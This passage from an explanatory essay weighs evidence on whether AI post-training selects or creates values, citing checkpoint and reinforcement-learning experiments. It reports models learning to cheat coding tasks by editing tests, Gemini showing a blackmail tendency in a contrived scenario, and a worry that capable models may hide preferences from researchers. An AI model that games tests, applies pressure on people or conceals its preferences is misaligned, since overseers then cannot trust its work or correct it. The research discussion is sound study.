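Experiments that gave different starting models the same reinforcement learning do not settle the question either. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks in which both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's choice between two coding styles matched the grader's preference. This measure rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi.

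The result seems to depend on which model is paired with which dataset, as it would if post-training selects values already learned. But Kimi may have learned less from the training, since Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss took it up faster and more strongly. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company.

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) found a similar contrast with good traits. Reinforcement learning on scenarios about truthfulness and related traits improved GPT-OSS-20B on a broad set of alignment tests, but had much weaker effects on two newer models. They suggest that the newer models had less room to improve and that the training data weren't good enough to help them.

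The experiment with opinions about cheese somewhat supports selection, because what each copy of Llama learned from the same ambiguous data depended on its earlier training. But that earlier training was a short extra stage, not ordinary pretraining.

A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues points slightly the other way. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than answer, a message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task about dice and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the dice task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the message, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. If post-training had changed only the Assistant's character, it shouldn't have affected what the model writes for the user. Marks and colleagues don't think such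 observations settle much.

The distinction between selecting values and creating them may also become less clear with each generation of models. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini showed a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario, which Google DeepMind traced largely to the teacher model that had written the training answers. A behaviour that reinforcement learning creates in one model can thus reach the next by imitation. Pretraining text also includes descriptions and transcripts of earlier chatbots, so later models learn those chatbots as characters. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says it is unclear whether anyone still has a base model with minimal ability to reason step by step, because developers now put worked reasoning into the late stages of pretraining.

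### Are AI values easier to study than human ones?

Researchers who study models seem to have a great advantage over psychologists because they can copy their subjects and run controlled experiments on them. Højmark and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of o3's training and give copies from each stage contradictory beliefs, 144 times in all, and neither step is possible with a person. Researchers can also check whether a prompt brings out a value in the base model before training begins, then vary only the amount of training. They can therefore study the dispute between selection and creation by experiment, which is rarely possible for disputes about human upbringing.

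The main objection is that the published crossed experiments are weak evidence about the models that matter most. They mostly fine-tune small open models briefly, often with LoRA, whereas the largest models go through long reinforcement learning. Lambert says that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining. He gives the example of Beam, which its developer pretrained on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks and then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for another four weeks. During reinforcement learning, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. In Samyani and Jozdien's experiment, each model made about 51,000 attempts, roughly 2,000 times fewer.

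Small experiments use less post-training than the largest models receive, which could bias the answer. If light training selects existing values and heavy training creates new ones, small experiments will keep supporting selection even if training creates new values in the largest models.

Copying is also least useful for the most expensive stage of training. A company can copy a finished model for almost nothing, but repeating a four-week run with a different seed or base model costs as much as the first run. Despite unusual access to OpenAI's checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues had only one run to study, which is closer to testing one child at four ages than to comparing families. They also worry that more capable models may recognise planted beliefs and hide their preferences, a problem psychologists know well from human subjects.

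This is a strong objection to applying the published results to the largest models, but a weaker objection to the method. Researchers can increase the amount of training in steps and measure whether the gap between base models levels off or keeps shrinking. The experiment that trained coding models without pretraining used about 100 billion tokens, so heavy post-training is feasible for outside researchers, though that experiment measured skills, not values. Companies could go further without repeating a training run by taking checkpoints from several points in the reinforcement learning of two different base models, fine-tuning them all on the same ambiguous data, and publishing how much the results differ at each point.
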